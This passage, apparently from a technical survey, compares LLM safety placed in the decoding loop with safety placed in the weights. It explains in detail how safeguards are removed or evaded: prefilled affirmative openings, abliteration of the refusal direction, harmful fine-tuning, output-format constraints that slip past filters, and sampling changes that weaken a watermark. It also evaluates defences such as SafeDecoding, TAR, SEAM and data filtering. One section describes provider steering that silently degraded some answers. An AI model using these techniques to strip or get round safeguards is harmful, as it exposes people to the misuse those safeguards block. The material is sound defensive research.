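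The baselines directly support the claim that a model without the decoding defense behaves according to its weights, but this doesn't imply that the model becomes harmful. Without SafeDecoding, Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused every plain AdvBench request because its developer had trained it to.

The conclusion follows if the person can choose freely between loops. Suppose an attack succeeds at a rate a₁ with the protection and a₀ without it. A person who wants the attack to succeed picks the loop with the higher rate and gets

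max(a₁, a₀)

which is never below a₀. For the optimised suffix on Vicuna, SafeDecoding makes a₁ 4%, but a₀ is still 100%. Publishing the protection might even help an attacker, since SafeDecoding's expert and the original model form the kind of pair that steering in reverse requires.

### Safe defaults

One objection is that most people keep the settings they are given. The *International AI Safety Report* says that many users will not have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, although highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. If a share q of the people who try something harmful use the protected loop, the average success rate is

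q × a₁ + (1 − q) × a₀

With q at 90%, a₁ at 4% and a₀ at 100%, the average is 13.6%, so a removable protection can prevent some harm. This is consistent with the removal argument, which concerns a person willing to change the loop.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) works out when removable safeguards are worth having in an economic model of open-weight releases. Other things being equal, they are worth it if

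δ × m > β × f × d

where m is the harm from opportunistic misuse, δ the share of it that the safeguards deter, f the friction they cause for people doing defensive work, d how widely such people use the model, and β the weight given to that friction. If the safeguards deter 30% of misuse that would do 10 units of harm, they are worth up to 3 units of friction. The result is only as good as the estimate of δ, which the model takes as given.

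δ may be small for decoding-level methods, for two reasons. First, someone who can search for an optimised suffix can probably also change a decoding program, so a default mostly stops people who ask plainly. On plain AdvBench requests, SafeDecoding lowered Vicuna's rate of harmful answers from 8% to 0%, a much smaller reduction than against the suffix. Second, Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, and a user can download one without knowing how to make it.

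A safety method in the default decoding loop helps more when the model has lost its trained refusals. ALIGNBEAM's large improvement on AdvBench came from tests that sent plain requests to such models and to base models. To get this benefit, the organisation that adapted the model would have to distribute it with the protected loop, and its users would have to keep using that loop.

### Moving the protection into the weights

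A developer could also use distillation to train the model to behave without steering as it does with steering. The protection would then no longer depend on the decoding loop.

SafeDecoding offers partial evidence that this can work. Its expert is an ordinary set of weights, and by itself it resisted the four attacks in the first table nearly as well as the full method, with attack success rates of 0% to 18%. But its usefulness score fell from 6.70 to 3.46 because it also refused many harmless requests. The decoding loop avoids this by using the expert for only two tokens, and only where the original model also gives the same tokens high probability. Distillation may not have to reduce usefulness this much. Xu and colleagues trained the expert on at most 72 refusals and no harmless requests, and they didn't train it to imitate SafeDecoding's output. Qi and colleagues mixed harmless instructions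 into their recovery training, and their model lost little usefulness.

Activation steering can go into the weights without distillation. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes a one-time edit that strengthens a safety direction permanently, the opposite of abliteration. Anyone who downloads the edited model gets the steering in every loop. The result is weight-level safety, so the removal argument no longer applies, but the user can still try to edit or retrain the model. (The section comparing weights with decoding takes up how well such changes hold.)

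Neither approach covers everything a decoding loop can do. Any-Depth Alignment stops an answer from outside the model, and the user cannot override the stop if the provider runs the check. A distilled model could learn to end its answer at the same point, but a user with the weights could ignore the end token and make the model continue.

### Keeping the loop with the provider

A user who never gets the weights cannot run a different decoding loop. Any-Depth Alignment is designed for this setting, which allows protections that a provider could not enforce on downloaded weights. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) studies small steering components whose strength a provider can change while the model runs. The provider could raise the strength for a session that looks suspicious, without retraining the model or ending the conversation. In tests, greater strength gave more protection but also led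 to more refusals of harmless requests.

This is the best-supported objection, but it leaves open-weight models unprotected. Casper and colleagues note that when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do the same for GPT-OSS-120B, which people download more than 3 million times a month, because it can't recall the copies. Keeping the weights private also isn't enough, since some interfaces still give users partial control over decoding, as the next section explains.

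### A model that fails without its protection

The most ambitious objection is that although people will remove the protection, the weights could be made to produce bad answers in an unprotected decoding loop, so a user would gain nothing by switching to one.

*Fool's Gold* (2026) comes closest to this. It trained a model while simulating an attack that removes refusal from the weights, so that the model would give unreliable answers after such an attack but otherwise behave much as before. The answers needn't all be wrong. If each of ten steps in a procedure independently has a 90% chance of being right, the whole procedure has only about a 35% chance, and the user can't tell which steps to distrust.

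However, that protection responds to a change in the weights. Someone who only replaces the decoding loop leaves the released weights unchanged, so the unreliable answers never appear. Forcing a prefix to get past the remaining refusals may not trigger the unreliable answers either, but the *Fool's Gold* results don't show whether it does.

Deleting the dangerous knowledge would avoid the need for a trigger, because the model would have little to reveal under any decoding loop. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested ways to do this after a developer discovers a dangerous capability. The removal had to withstand fine-tuning and abliteration and leave other useful skills intact, and no method met all the requirements. The experiments used factual recall and running code as harmless substitutes, so they don't directly measure how hard it is to delete weapons knowledge.

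A developer could instead train a model to answer badly in an ordinary decoding loop, and build a decoding component that both corrects the answers and enforces safety. If the developer publishes the component, users can study it and try to remove the safety check while keeping the correction. If the developer runs it only on its own machines, users depend on the developer for every good answer, and the downloaded weights are of little use to them.

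## When the provider runs the decoding

The removal argument does not apply to a hosted model, because the user never gets the weights and so can't run them in a different decoding loop. The user fills in the fields of a request, and the provider decides which fields exist and what they do. In the toy example, the child now sends her question to a computer that her parents run. She can set the temperature or write the first word of the answer only if their form has a box for it.

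The provider can also add checks that no field can switch off. Anthropic runs separate safety classifiers alongside its Claude Opus 5.5 model. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists one for cybersecurity and one for biology. When a classifier blocks a request, the interface returns a refusal code that names the policy area. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) also mention refusals that arrive partway through a streamed answer. A user who changes how the model picks its words can change the text being checked, but can't stop the classifiers from running.

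Providers can steer the model too. The system card for Claude Fable 5, published in June 2026, described safeguards against requests about developing frontier language models. These safeguards would make answers less effective by modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors or fine-tuning a small set of parameters, and would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable's other restrictions visibly redirected users to a weaker model, but according to Fortune (2026), these safeguards could weaken an answer without the user knowing. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

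Within days Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). By September, the release notes listed frontier model development among the refusal categories, so open refusals have probably replaced at least some of the hidden steering. The user couldn't undo the steering in either form. They could only bypass it, and a bypass is harder to find without knowing when the steering is on.

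### Anthropic's removal of prefilled answers

Anthropic used to teach its customers to prefill an answer, which meant writing its opening for the model to continue. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called this a "powerful technique" for skipping introductions, getting a fixed format or keeping a character consistent in role-play. A customer who wanted JSON, a text format for data, could prefill an opening brace, and the model would go straight into the data. Even then, Anthropic did not offer prefilling when the model wrote out extended reasoning before answering.

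Starting with the Claude 4.6 models in February 2026, a request that ends with a partly written answer, called a prefill, returns an error. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* attributes the change to usefulness rather than safety, saying that the models are now intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most uses of a prefill no longer need one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls prefilling a "more powerful" technique than inserting complete earlier answers and notes that users can no longer do it, but doesn't say why Anthropic removed it. Kien Do, of the security company Trend Micro, argues that prefilling is a security problem because it lets the caller control the first tokens, where safety training is concentrated. Anthropic may or may not have had the same concern.

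The change blocks affirmative openings and also stops the steering attack in *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs*, which works only if the user can write the start of the answer.

With the replacements Anthropic recommends for prefilling, the customer requests an opening instead of imposing it. To resume an interrupted answer, for example, the customer now quotes its last words in a new message and asks the model to continue. *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, by ProAndMax, describes a small program that automatically converts old prefills into instructions. The model can decline either kind of request, which is why Li and colleagues found the same passage far less effective in the prompt than at the start of the answer.

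Claude models older than 4.6 still accept prefills, though their number is shrinking. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026. Users can also still write complete earlier turns in the model's name. An attacker who can't start the model's answer with "Yes" can invent a conversation in which the model already agreed to a similar request, then make a new one. This should be a weaker attack, because the model begins a fresh turn, which is where shallow safety training works best. Anthropic tests for it, and found Opus 4.6 slightly less vulnerable than Opus 4.5.

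### Other controls that Anthropic has withdrawn

The prefill was the first of several controls to go.

| Control | Claude models that reject or ignore it | What users still have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced opening | 4.6 models and later | Requests for an opening, complete earlier turns |
| Temperature, top-k, top-p | Opus 4.7, Haiku 5.5 | The settings on some older models, including Sonnet 4.6 |
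| Forcing the model to call a tool | Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Structured output formats |
| Switching reasoning off | Opus 5.5 and the Fable models | A setting for how much effort the model makes |

OpenRouter lists the sampling settings as unsupported from Opus 4.7 onward. Anthropic dropped them from its Python library in August 2026 and warned in October that Haiku 5.5 may return an error if code sets them. Anthropic gave no reason for either change in its release notes, and neither company mentioned safety in these notices.

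Keeping reasoning on probably helps safety. In an automated audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model was more likely to comply with harmful requests when the auditor disabled extended thinking or set the effort to low. Struppek and colleagues similarly found that GPT-OSS-120B resisted forced openings much better when it reasoned before answering. On Opus 5.5, users can no longer skip the reasoning but can still choose low effort.

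Fixing the temperature helps less, because the user can keep asking. At a fixed temperature of 1, the toy model that refuses firmly still has a 28.5% chance of outputting "Yes" at least once in fifty tries. But a provider can see repeated tries, which it couldn't do if the model ran on a private computer. If the provider stops answering after the tenth try, the chance falls to 6.5%. Anthropic can restrict or ban accounts. Since October 2026, companies that resell access to Claude can identify which customer sent each request, so Anthropic can act against that customer instead of the whole company. Attackers who spread their tries over many accounts would be harder to stop.

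An interface can reject an unsupported setting or ignore it. OpenRouter ignores the three sampling settings for Opus 4.7, so a researcher who sets a high temperature through OpenRouter and gets the usual refusals might conclude that the model resists temperature attacks, even though the temperature never changed.

### What other providers allow

Providers differ most on whether they allow forced openings (prefilling). *First tokens*, an article the security company Invicti published before Anthropic's change, described prefilling as a feature that most providers offered. At least one large provider, Google, has accepted it more recently. In 2026, Brůna, Bridges and Ek used forced openings to get harmful answers from Google's hosted Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A user's bug report on Google's developer forum, *HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model*, describes a file-creation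 feature that works with Gemini but fails with Claude, apparently because it relies on a prefill. The report is weaker evidence that Google accepts prefills, since the software may build its requests to the two models differently.

Sampling settings don't work on every OpenAI or Kimi model either, though neither company has removed them across the board.

Token biases and probabilities are harder to compare. OpenRouter, an intermediary, has fields for both in its general interface, but they work only if the company running the model supports them. The large providers agree most on output formats. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let users require an answer in a particular structure.

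### A watermark that depends on sampling

A change in decoding can also weaken a text watermark. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text to comply with the European Union's AI Act, starting with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the watermark changes only the source of randomness. When several words would do equally well, an ordinary decoding loop picks one using an arbitrary random number. The watermarking loop derives that number from a secret key and the preceding words, so anyone with the key can later check whether the choices match the key. In Raschka's description, the key produces a score for each candidate word, and sampling favours words with high scores.

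A simplified version shows why sampling settings matter. Suppose the key gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1, with equal chance. The loop draws two candidates with the usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or either one if they tie. After "The weather today was cold and", the model gives "grey" a probability p of 75% and "overcast" 25%. If the two draws are the same word, its score is 1 half the time. If they differ, at least one of them has a score of 1 three quarters of the time. The chosen word therefore has a score of 1 with probability

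1/2 + p(1 − p)/2

which is 59.4%, compared with 50% for text written without the key. Averaged over possible keys, "grey" still appears 75% of the time. The table shows how the signal changes with the settings, and how many such choices a detector would need for the excess to reach four standard errors.

| Settings | Chosen word has a score of 1 | Choices needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T = 1, no cut | 59.4% | about 460 |
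| T = 2, no cut | 61.6% | about 300 |
| T = 0.5, no cut | 54.5% | about 1,980 |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.7 | 50% | No number is enough |
| Greedy decoding | 50% | No number is enough |

In the last two rows, "grey" is the only candidate left, so the key doesn't affect the choice. The same happens at ordinary settings when only one word is right, as in Anthropic's example of the "4" after "2 + 2 =".

This dependence appears in Anthropic's notices. According to the release notes of 3 November 2026, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 "might not carry" the watermark if the request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives the same warning for six models: Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5. The warning doesn't cover Opus 4.7 and later models, most likely because their users can't change these settings.

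Anthropic doesn't explain the warning. The arithmetic shows why a low temperature or a tight cut would weaken the watermark, but the warning also covers higher temperatures, which should strengthen it. Perhaps Anthropic's software handles requests with unusual settings separately. Either way, the watermark is applied in the decoding loop. Anthropic describes it as "applied at the model level", but by this it means that every Claude product has it. If Anthropic published the weights, anyone could run them in a decoding loop without the key.

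### Output formats as a way around refusal

A provider enforces a structured output format the same way it enforces a grammar, by excluding every token that would break it. If the permitted tokens don't include the start of a refusal, the model can't begin one.

In the toy model, the parents' training raised the logit of "No" from 1 to 3 and left "Yes" at 2 and "Maybe" at 0. Under a format that excludes "No", the original and trained models both give "Yes" 88.1% of the time, because the training changed only the logit that the format removes.

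Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Output Constraints as Attack Surface*, turned output constraints into an attack on hosted and open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Using one query per harmful request, the attack succeeded 96.2% of the time on average across five sets of requests. The answers averaged 82.6% on StrongREJECT, so they did more than avoid refusal phrases. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now old, and the success rate may be quite different on current hosted models.

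The finding matters most for filters. A prompt can look harmless when the harmful intent is in the format specification, which is sent in a separate field. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that the attack got past most filters that examine prompts, including ones that OpenAI and Google were using. A provider therefore needs to check the format as well as the prompt. This should take little computation, because the whole specification is available before the model generates any text. Also checking the answer takes more computation, since the text arrives piece by piece, but it catches harmful content regardless of which field caused it.

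No large provider seems to have announced a change in response to this attack. Anthropic's newer models reject forced tool calls, which also constrain how an answer begins, but Anthropic recommends structured outputs as the replacement for both forced tool calls and prefills. That replacement can be reasonable if the provider inspects both the format and the answer. Classifiers that can stop an answer midway, like those on Opus 5.5, could check the answer, provided they recognise harmful content when it is spread across the fields of a data structure.

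### What legitimate users lose

Developers lost prefilling, a convenient tool, with little notice. ProAndMax complained that Anthropic gave no deprecation period, so programs with prefills throughout their code stopped working. Most uses have substitutes, though. Structured outputs can enforce a data format more thoroughly than a prefilled opening brace, and an instruction usually prevents an unwanted introduction to the response.

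Some customers had used prefills to get past unnecessary refusals. Anthropic says that Claude now refuses more appropriately and that a clear request should be enough. Its tests give this some support, since Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of excessive refusals among the Claude models it compared. But provider-run classifiers also make mistakes. In September 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for early refusals in three categories where it measured few false positives, including biology, but still did not charge for them in the other categories. This suggests that wrongful blocks in those other categories were common enough to affect what customers should pay.

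Researchers have fewer substitutes for prefilling. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* notes that safety-relevant studies often rely on it. Without prefilling, outsiders can't test whether a hosted model would still refuse after starting to comply, and a low rate of harmful answers to plain requests doesn't show that it would. Even Anthropic's published audit of Opus 4.6 measured only the insertion of complete turns, on the grounds that users could no longer use prefilling, the stronger technique. Anthropic could fill this gap by letting outside researchers apply for prefilling on current models, as they already can to keep using a retired one.

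Removing prefills seems worthwhile, because they enabled one of the most effective attacks on decoding and ordinary customers can manage without them. The safety case for removing sampling settings is weaker. Howard and colleagues found that most refusals persisted on a single try, even at a high temperature. Removing these settings would also take away a simple way for customers to make answers more repeatable or more varied.

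## Comparing safety in the weights with safety in decoding

Safety in the weights is copied along with the model, while a protection in the decoding loop is not. People who favour weight-level safety usually cite this difference, and the removal argument depends on it. But someone who has the weights can edit them, and a forced prefix can get past trained refusals without any editing. Weight-level safety is therefore stronger only if it is hard to edit out and also holds against attacks on decoding.

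### Two ways to edit out refusal

One way to remove safety training from a model's weights is to fine-tune the model on harmful requests with harmful answers. In Qi and colleagues' tests, a hundred examples and a few updates were enough.

Abliteration needs no training. The attacker runs the model on some harmful requests and some harmless ones, and averages its activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction r. If a layer with weights W turns its input x into Wx, the attacker can remove the part of the result that lies along r in two ways:

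(I − r rᵀ)(W x) = [(I − r rᵀ) W] x, where I is the identity matrix

Abliteration removes a model's refusal direction, r, from its layer outputs. An attacker can do this by changing the activations every time the model runs, or by editing the weights once and saving the file. If r = (1, 0) and a layer outputs (3, 4), both methods give (0, 4). *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), the paper behind the method, points out this equivalence. Reversed steering could go further and push the first number below zero. Someone who runs their own copy of a model can therefore abliterate it while it runs, without changing the stored weights.

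According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, abliteration takes less computation than fine-tuning and degrades answers to harmless questions less. It still has side effects, however. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two recent models with their abliterated copies. The copies bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 7.4 for Qwen3, and expressed less uncertainty when criticising their own decisions. These changes matter to someone who wants an agent to make decisions, though probably less to someone who wants information the original model would refuse to give.

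Newer models don't consistently resist abliteration better than older ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent releases with their predecessors and measured how often each still refused after abliteration. The refusal rate was 36.9 percentage points higher in the newer OLMo model, 10.7 higher in the newer Qwen, 4.7 higher in the newer Gemma and 1.2 lower in the newer Mistral Small. The margin of error on each difference was about 15 points, so only the OLMo difference exceeds it. The Gemma result reversed under another removal method, with the older model refusing 26.6% of requests and the newer one 0.6%.

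### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, rehearses the attack during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model that already has a safeguard. They fine-tune a copy on harmful examples for several steps and measure how unsafe it has become. Then they adjust the original so that the same attack would work less well, and repeat. With θ for the weights, they minimise

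λ₁ × average of L_safety(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_harmless(θ)

For refusals, L_safety is low when the attacked copy is still more likely to give a refusal than a harmful answer. The other term keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two terms.

Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to suppress knowledge, and the results depended heavily on the choice of L_safety. When they only made harmful text improbable after the attack, the model resisted the attacker's first few steps but not later ones. When they instead pushed the attacked copy to spread its probability evenly over all tokens, the model eventually resisted the whole simulated attack.

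SEAM, the method of *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), aims to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient on harmless ones. An attacker who takes a small step of size η to lower the harmful loss changes the harmless loss by about

−η (g_h · g_b)

SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and benign tasks point in opposite directions (g_h · g_b < 0). Every training step towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at everything else. Before any attack, SEAM training lowered the average score on four standard tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%.

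TAR and SEAM both depend on the attacker taking gradient steps. Forcing a prefix and abliteration don't require any, and Tamirisa and colleagues state that they consider only attackers who fine-tune. The protection against fine-tuning is also limited. *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 such defences, including TAR and SEAM, and found that all of them obscure the path to harmful behaviour without removing the behaviour, so an attacker who plans for the defence can get past it.

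### Attacks that skip the fine-tuning

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests a forced prefix and abliteration on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as released and after further training with SEAM or TAR. The prefix was the same generic agreement for every request. The table gives success rates on three sets of harmful requests, as judged by a language model.

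| Requests | Model | No attack | Fixed prefix | Abliteration | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | Ordinary | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | Ordinary | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | Ordinary | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
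| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

TAR hinders abliteration considerably, but SEAM hardly does. The prefix adds 7 points on the ordinary model with BeaverTails and 4 under SEAM, so it looks like a much weaker attack than abliteration.

Part of that gap comes from the number of tries. The prefix had one try per request. For abliteration, Kuo and colleagues made 96 differently edited versions of the model and counted a success if any of them gave a harmful answer. They also report what happens with fewer versions, picked either at random or by their results on separate requests. These are the rates on BeaverTails:

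| Edited versions tried | SEAM, random | SEAM, picked | TAR, random | TAR, picked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4% | 58% | 5% | 6% |
| 10 | 26% | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| 96 (all) | 73% | 73% | 26% | 26% |

A single random edit does no better than the prefix. The 58% for a single picked edit is probably the best figure to compare with the prefix's 6%, since a real attacker would test some edits and keep one that works. Under TAR, a single picked edit gets 6%, less than the prefix gets. The 26% for all 96 versions may also include judge errors, since even a rate of three independent false positives per thousand answers would give about a 25% chance of at least one over 96 tries.

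The prefix was also weak because it was a generic affirmation. Struppek and colleagues found that these work much worse than affirmations that mention the specific request. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that a better prefix might do more. Their results are therefore little evidence of how well SEAM or TAR would hold up against an attacker who writes prefixes carefully.

On some models, the prefix did better than abliteration. With a small Qwen model under SEAM, the prefix raised the success rate from 1% to 34%, while abliteration reached only 16% despite its many tries. Together they reached 63%. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama under SEAM, they reached 20% and 41% separately and 80% together. Plausibly, they get past different obstacles, since a prefix skips the tokens where a refusal normally starts and abliteration weakens the tendency to refuse at every token.

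*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, apparently a shorter version of the same study, concludes that current defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". The abliteration results fit that description only loosely, because they suggest that refusal depends on a single internal direction, which is a different weakness from dependence on the first few tokens.

TAR's good results come with two reservations. First, the model lost a lot of ability. It scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 63.0% under SEAM and 68.0% for the ordinary model, and a model that gets more ordinary questions wrong may also give worse harmful answers. (Abliteration lowered the ordinary model's score by only one point.) Second, the figures for TAR vary widely between experiments. Kuo and colleagues report 33% for abliteration on HarmBench in their main results and 77% in the test of smaller budgets,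 for what should be the same full search. In a further experiment with a different judge, abliteration succeeded on 83.0% of held-out BeaverTails requests, compared with 26% in the main results.

### Training against abliteration

As a remedy, Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which uses TAR's idea of rehearsing the attack during training. ART abliterates a copy of the model where this makes harmful answers most likely, then adjusts the original so that harmful answers become less likely even after abliteration.

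On Gemma3-1B, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% on the ordinary model, from 80% to 64% under SEAM and from 76% to 55% under TAR. It also lowered the fixed prefix's success rate on the ordinary model from 20% to 5%, but raised that model's refusals of harmless requests from none to 11%. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, with the other judge, ART cut abliteration from 99.0% to 65.0% but left fine-tuning at about 77%. Adding TAR brought fine-tuning down to 43.0%, with abliteration at 67.0%. Both rates are lower than on the undefended model, but an attacker who can choose between the two methods would still succeed on two thirds of requests.

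Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, go further and try to give a model several independent ways to refuse. (In engineering, a system fails closed if it denies access when a part breaks.) They look for a direction whose removal disables refusal, then train the model to refuse while that direction is missing. Next they look for a new direction, remove both, and train again, for ten rounds. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far, the activations h during training become

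h − Q Qᵀ h

On Llama3-8B, removing all ten directions after the training let only 1% of harmful requests through. In a control, the researchers removed only the latest direction in each round, so the model could keep relying on earlier ones. Removing all ten directions from that model let 97% through. Across four models, removing one freshly computed direction succeeded on an average of 75% of requests before the training and 2.5% after it.

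Coalson and Hong also tested forced prefixes of 5 to 25 tokens, which their training didn't include. The training still lowered the average attack success rate across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three of the models stayed at or below 5.5%, but Llama3-8B still gave harmful answers to between 83.5% and 87.5% of requests. The same model had kept refusing after ten refusal directions were removed. A likely reason is that every refusal in its training started at the first token, so it learned many ways to begin a refusal but got no practice at stopping a harmful answer it had already begun. That can't fully explain the result, because the same training worked well on other models. Resistance to abliteration doesn't guarantee resistance to prefixes, and Coalson and Hong suggest that some models also need training against prefixes. Recovery examples and PRESTO are existing candidates for this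 training.

### A common test

Developers of these defences have mostly tested them in their own ways, and often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps. Other teams attacking the same defences find that the best ones last a few hundred. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against the same nine attacks in *TAMPERBENCH*. Eight attacks were forms of fine-tuning, and one disturbed the model's internal representations as it ran. For each model and attack, they searched over 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth.

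Every model failed under its worst attack, which scored above 0.74 on the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1. Larger models did no better in a limited trial. Harmful fine-tuning took Llama-3-70B to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. TAR reduced the worst score for Llama-3-8B from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score before any attack from 45% to about 18%. About 8 points of that loss came from not following the answer format and the rest from wrong answers.

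Without the cap on lost ability, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful answered only 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, down from 59%, so its harmful answers were probably of little use.

Hossain and colleagues found one case where such defences help, which is a much weaker attack with few training steps and very little harmful data. In that case, a defence named Booster cut the score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 once they had tuned it. Booster may therefore protect against accidental damage or a low-effort attack.

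The nine attacks did not include abliteration or forced prefixes. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tests both on Qwen3.5-9B, a small Llama with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into its pretraining. Combining a forced prefix with hostile instructions substantially increased harmful answers, and so did abliteration, which removes the refusal direction. The SafeLM results suggest that starting safety training earlier is not enough if the model can still write harmful answers and has only learned to refuse.

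### Leaving the knowledge out

The defences so far teach a model to withhold something it can write. A developer can also try to keep the model from ever learning it. Suppose the toy model's training text includes the parents' notes, which say that the present is in the wardrobe. Safety training can teach the model to answer "I can't tell you", but if the child types "It is in the", "wardrobe" is still the most likely next word. If the parents remove the notes before training, the model can only guess how to complete that prefix. Changing the sampling settings or reversing the steering won't improve the guess, because the fact is not in the weights.

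O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They removed documents about biology that could be used for weapons, and measured the effect with questions that are a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. They flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in a milder version of the filter, a classifier then decided which flagged documents to drop from the final stage of training. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage. Filtering did not lower scores on unrelated subjects.

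The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text left them unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful material.

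In absolute terms, this is not a high barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. Building the documents and questions for their stand-in topic and related topics cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise.

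Information in the prompt defeats filtering more easily. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before the question, the filtered models did well, just as the toy model would if the child pasted in her parents' notes. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood the combination of passages in the prompt and fine-tuning. The researchers observe that someone who can search for the passage could also read it without a model. That is fair for simple facts, though a model might still help a reader who doesn't understand the passage.

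Filtering training data also seems to limit a model's knowledge but not its willingness to behave harmfully. Models trained without toxic text are not reliably harder to turn toxic, and some are more vulnerable to certain prompt attacks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or compliance requires no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. Filters can also miss text they are meant to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes an early language model that could still produce basic French from cues in the prompt, although its developers had tried to remove French text from its training data.

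Later work tries to strengthen the effect. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that filtering suppresses unwanted knowledge more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) add active suppression, using medicine as a harmless example. They filter medical documents out of the training text, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they take one step that makes some of the removed documents less probable. They then measure how much medical text an attacker needs to make a model with about a billion parameters predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one.

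| Protection | Tokens of medical text needed |
| --- | --- |
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

With suppression during training, the attack needs twenty times as many tokens as it does with filtering alone, and the ratio grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train a model of this size. The figures are also far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, mostly because predicting medical prose is an easier target than answering specialist questions. Neither number transfers directly to a large current model.

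### Terms of a fair comparison

A comparison between the two kinds of safety has to fix what the attacker can do. For a given attacker, the value of a protection is the best success rate they could reach without it minus the best they can reach with it:

value = max s₀(a) − max s₁(a), where a runs over the attacks open to that attacker

Measured this way, SafeDecoding is worth 96 points on Vicuna against someone who can only send an optimised suffix, and nothing against someone who runs their own loop. For SEAM and TAR, the BeaverTails results of Kuo and colleagues give these values:

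| What the attacker can do | Ordinary model | Value of SEAM | Value of TAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask plainly | 13% | 11 points | 8 points |
| Also force the generic prefix | 20% | 14 points | 11 points |
| Also abliterate | 86% | 13 points | 58 points |

An attacker who controls the decoding loop can remove all the value of decoding-level safety, whereas weight-level safety keeps some value even against an attacker who can edit the weights. The baseline in each case is the same model without the protection, because a comparison with an unrelated model would mix the effect of the protection with the effects of other differences.

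Tests that use only prompts can't fill in the lower rows of such a table. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compares the problem to designing buildings, which must bear several times their expected load, and recommends also testing models with changes to their weights and activations.

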